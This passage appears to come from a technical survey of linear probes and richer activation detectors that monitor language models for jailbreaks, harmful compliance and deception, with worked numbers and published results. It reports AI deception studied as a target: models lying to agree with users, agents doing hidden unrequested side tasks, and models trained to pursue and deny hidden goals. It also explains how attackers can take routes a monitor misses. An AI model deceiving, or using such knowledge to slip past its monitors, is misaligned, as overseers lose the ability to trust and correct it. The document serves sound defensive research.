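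Researchers can check whether they have undercounted the directions a switch needs by adding known routes one at a time, in many different orders, and recording the number of directions needed after each addition. If the number is still rising when they run out of routes, it is only a lower bound. If it levels off early, a few directions may cover most routes of the kinds they tested, though an attacker might still find a route that needs another direction.

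## What do extra coordinates buy, and what do they cost?

When a switch has several routes, extra coordinates can help a detector catch cases that one direction would mostly miss, and they can show which route a case took. However, the detector then needs more labelled examples and higher thresholds, and it still misses any route that its coordinates don't cover. The gains in published tests are often smaller than theory suggests, because a single direction does well once its training data include every route.

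### An illustration with one, four and nine routes

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose harmless activations vary independently along every axis, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of k routes to harmful compliance moves the activation by 3 standard deviations along its own axis, and the axes are perpendicular. The detector is allowed to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

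With one route, the threshold is 2.33, because harmless cases score above that 1% of the time. Harmful cases score 3 on average, so the detector misses one only if chance variation lowers its score by more than 0.67, and it catches 75% of them.

With k routes, a direction that serves them all equally has k entries of 1/√k, which gives it a length of one. Harmless scores along it still have a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold stays at 2.33. But each route now raises the score by only 3/√k, and the share of cases caught is

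1 − Φ(2.33 − 3/√k),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a harmless score falls below z.

Alternatively, the detector can watch every axis and flag a prompt if any score exceeds a threshold t. A harmless prompt stays below all k thresholds with probability Φ(t)^k. To keep the total false positive rate at 1%, this probability must be 0.99, so t has to rise as k grows. The detector then catches

1 − Φ(t − 3) × Φ(t)^(k−1)

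of the harmful cases.

| Routes | Shift along the shared direction | Caught by the shared direction | Threshold on each axis | Caught by watching every axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 20% | 2.81 | 58% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 9% | 3.06 | 48% |

Watching every axis nearly triples detection with four routes and raises it fivefold with nine. The shared direction's AUROC would understate the problem, since it would still be 0.86 with four routes and 0.76 with nine. Aiming the direction at one route wouldn't help much either, because it would catch 75% of cases on that route but only 1% on the others, or about 20% on average if four routes are equally common.

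Each added axis makes harmful cases on the other routes harder to detect, even if no attacker uses that axis. If all the harmful cases take one route, watching eight unnecessary axes lowers detection from 75% to 48%, and watching 99 lowers it to 24%. If a harmful prompt takes a tenth route perpendicular to all nine watched axes, its scores on those axes look the same as a harmless prompt's, so the detector would flag it 1% of the time, which is its false positive rate.

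### Truth and negation

The best-known example outside refusal is the failure of truth probes on negated statements, described earlier. In 2024, *Truth is Universal* explained it by approximating each activation as

**a** ≈ **m** + τ**g** + τp**s**.

Here **m** is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector **g** is the general truth direction, and **s** is the polarity direction.

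Truth therefore moves plain statements along **g** + **s** and negated ones along **g** − **s**. A detector trained only on plain statements learns roughly **g** + **s**. On negated statements, its score changes with truth in proportion to

(**g** + **s**) · (**g** − **s**) = |**g**|² − |**s**|².

If **s** is longer than **g**, the detector ranks false negated statements above true ones, and if the two have the same length, it does no better than chance. This fits the reversed rankings that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers, where the polarity direction dominated.

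Two dimensions are needed to explain the failure, but one is enough to avoid it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, **g** alone separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. The detector proposed in *Truth is Universal* uses **g** as its main coordinate. It adds a second coordinate, which separates plain from negated sentences, only because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. The paper compared this detector with two that use a single direction, all trained on both kinds of statement:

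| Detector | Accuracy on unseen topics | Accuracy on lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |

The role-play test had only 104 replies, so the two-coordinate detector's lead over the difference in means amounts to three or four replies. The gap between the two single-direction methods was much larger, so the choice of direction can matter more than adding a second coordinate.

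*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found the same failure in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The general direction again avoided it, with an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements. When all the statements were plain, adding a second coordinate barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.938 to 0.931 on common facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 on more obscure ones.

On a mixture of two datasets, the paper's single axis had an AUROC of 0.638, and adding a second axis raised it only to 0.651. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.841. The probe also reads a single direction, so the gap between it and the single axis shows that the axis was a poor choice, not that one direction is too few. The paper, however, treats such gaps as evidence that truth occupies more dimensions when the material is varied.

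Other work has found limits to truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only more capable models have consistent truth directions, which simple linear probes can find. Poulis and colleagues found that even in these models, probes can do poorly on harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. For sums with three operations, a probe trained on the same kind of sum reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked the model to check the answer. A linear probe can already use every direction at its layer, so adding linear coordinates from that layer would not fix this.

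### One direction for many kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of falsehoods in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained linear probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes were close to guessing (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie.

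One linear probe trained on all the kinds of deception together did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe, so one coordinate worked about as well as several. The kinds shared a direction that probes trained on narrower data had not found. Ying and colleagues still warn that a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

They also give a useful way to tell whether two probes really provide different information. If **u** and **v** are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, their measure is

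**u**ᵀΣ**v** / √[(**u**ᵀΣ**u**)(**v**ᵀΣ**v**)].

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between their directions. Two directions can be far apart in a space of 8,192 dimensions and still give nearly the same scores, because activations hardly vary along most of those dimensions. If the correlation is close to 1, the second probe adds little to the first.

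### Detectors that combine layers and tokens

A detector can read many features and still produce one score with one threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector and trained a linear probe on it. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers always gave worse results.

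The probe gained from the extra features without dividing its false positives among separate thresholds. It also needed little computation. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 entries, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers.

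Kramár and colleagues compared probes that combine information from different tokens. Most of their designs have several "heads", each with its own learned direction for scoring tokens. In one design, each head averages its scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to some tokens than others, and the probe uses the highest average. In another, each head uses only its highest-scoring token. The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks:

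| Probe | Overall error | False alarms on very long harmless prompts | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, averaged over all tokens | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Window averages, 10 heads | 2.64% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Window averages, 20 heads | 2.74% | 1.0% | 5.19% |
| Highest token per head | 5.35% | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Highest token per head, 20 heads | 38.14% | 82.14% | 0.0% |

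The single direction missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt, probably because averaging over so many tokens weakened the signal. Changing how the probe combined tokens fixed most of this. Adding heads did not help, and in one design it made the results much worse. The long harmless prompts had an average length of more than 900,000 tokens, so a head that uses only its highest-scoring token has about that many chances to raise a false alarm. Adding heads multiplies those chances, as adding axes does in the illustration.

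David and colleagues also found that the choice of tokens can matter more than the number of directions. In the worst 5% of cases, typing errors lowered a harmful message's score by at least 0.49 when a linear probe read one token, compared with 0.022 when a linear probe averaged over the message's tokens. Averaging removed most of the drop, and more complex probes reduced it further, to less than 0.001.

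Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) show the clearest gain for richer detectors in *Telling FIBS*. They gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks and a hidden side task that the user had not requested. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything unrequested, supplied the answer themselves and read the agent's activations. One detector averaged linear probes from up to six layers. The richer detectors combined information across layers and tokens.

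On every larger model except Kimi K3, all the designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other. On Kimi K3, the richer detectors reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the averaged linear probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that this model keeps its earlier reasoning in the prompt, but did not find the cause. The benefit of extra capacity can therefore vary a lot between models and is hard to predict.

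### A detector built from tensor factors

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, extracted 20 coordinates from each layer. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-dimensional block, or tensor, indexed by prompt n, token t and activation entry j. They then approximated the block as

X(n, t, j) ≈ Σ a_r(n) b_r(t) c_r(j),

where the sum runs over 20 factors. Each factor r has a direction c_r, a pattern across tokens b_r and a weight a_r for each prompt. The 20 weights describe the prompt, and a small classifier uses them to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

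To block attacks, they projected a new prompt's activations onto the factors at each layer and skipped the layers where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose refusal training had been disabled, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 answers intact.

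The 78 attacks counted as blocked include some where the reply became repetitive or incoherent, so this is not a detection rate. The range of attacks was also narrow, mostly role-play, personas and direct instructions to ignore safety rules. The test contained no optimised suffixes, and its jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks. Most of the 22 failures were persona or role-play attacks, even though the training data included attacks of that kind.

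Kadali and Papalexakis don't compare their method with a single direction or with skipping random layers, so we don't know whether the 20 factors help. If the classifier is a logistic regression, as in the formula they give, it still uses only one direction at each layer, like any other linear probe.

### Naming the route and choosing a repair

Separate coordinates can also show what kind of case a detector has found. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much this could help detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model the same factual statements under an honest and a deceptive instruction, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They varied the instruction to train probes for 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure.

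Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues used the test results to choose the best probes. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time. On artificial examples of a known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

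Labelled examples helped far more than a well-chosen name. Probes trained on part of a dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten datasets. The probes' scores fell into four groups, so the 16 names didn't correspond to 16 independent coordinates.

Knowing which kind of case they face could help developers choose a repair. In *HARC*, for example, training the harm and refusal signals to rise together helped least against code obfuscation, where both signals were weak. A monitor that reads both signals could identify cases this repair is unlikely to fix, although many harmless prompts would also have low readings on both.

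Ying and colleagues tested repairs more directly by steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. The direction that detects the most kinds of lie was not the best one for correcting them. This general direction lowered the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 7%, while directions specific to one kind of truth raised them by about 5% on average. These effects are small, and the test favoured directions learned from facts. The general direction also included variation related to flattering the user, and the direction for that kind of lie lowered the odds even more.

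### The costs

Using more coordinates usually requires more labelled data. If 1,000 labelled attacks are spread evenly over nine routes, there are only about 111 examples for estimating each axis. Suppose that, in the illustration, a small sample leaves each estimated axis 30 degrees off, which reduces the shift along it from 3 to 2.6. Detection then falls from 75% to 61% with one route, and from 48% to 33% with nine.

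The amount of data needed varies widely. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 152,980 labelled conversations from 28 kinds of source, and their detectors were still improving with that much data. Cunningham and colleagues found no benefit from using more than about a quarter of their data, perhaps because they were detecting a narrower kind of harm. Prompt length can also make training expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts made it 22 times as expensive, but that some designs did nearly as well when trained only on short ones.

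Extra coordinates can also overfit the known routes. A detector with one axis for each known attack may do very well on those attacks but no better than a simpler detector on a new one, so held-out testing matters more as detectors become more complex. Similarly, in the sampling results described earlier, more dimensions did not always improve the estimates.

Extra axes make calibration harder because they must share the permitted false positives. If 1% of harmless prompts may be flagged, each of nine thresholds should flag only about 0.11%. In a sample of 10,000 harmless prompts, about 11 would score above each threshold, compared with 100 for a single 1% threshold, so the typical relative error in the estimated rate rises from 10% to 30%. Developers can avoid this by putting all the scores on one scale and setting one threshold for the highest score. But if one axis varies more in real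 use than it did in the sample, it will cause most of the false alarms.

A detector with more coordinates is also harder to explain. Someone reviewing a flag from a nine-axis detector has to know what each axis measures and whether it still measures that after a model update. If the detector is a small neural network that mixes layers and tokens, it may have no separate axes to inspect.

### When a single coordinate is better

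A single coordinate is better when there is only one important route, when all the known routes move activations in similar directions, or when there are too few labelled examples to learn several axes reliably. If the aim is only to predict which of two outcomes will follow, a good estimate of the committor is enough.

In the illustration with four routes, if the most common route accounts for more than about 77% of cases, a detector that watches only that route's direction catches more cases than one that watches all four axes. With nine routes, the threshold is about 64%. This assumes the mix of routes stays the same, but an attacker who learns about the single-direction detector can switch to a route it catches only 1% of the time.

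A single number sometimes works as well as a complex detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models that they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, and their most complex probe had 0.908. But on the hidden side tasks, with both methods at a 1% false positive rate, the best probes caught more cases than the comparison did.

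Developers can also use a single coordinate to decide which cases need a closer look. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe checked all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system combined the two scores and refused 0.05% of requests. Because the first threshold only triggers another check, developers can set it low enough to catch weak signals. A request that takes a route that doesn't raise the probe's score would still never reach the larger classifier.
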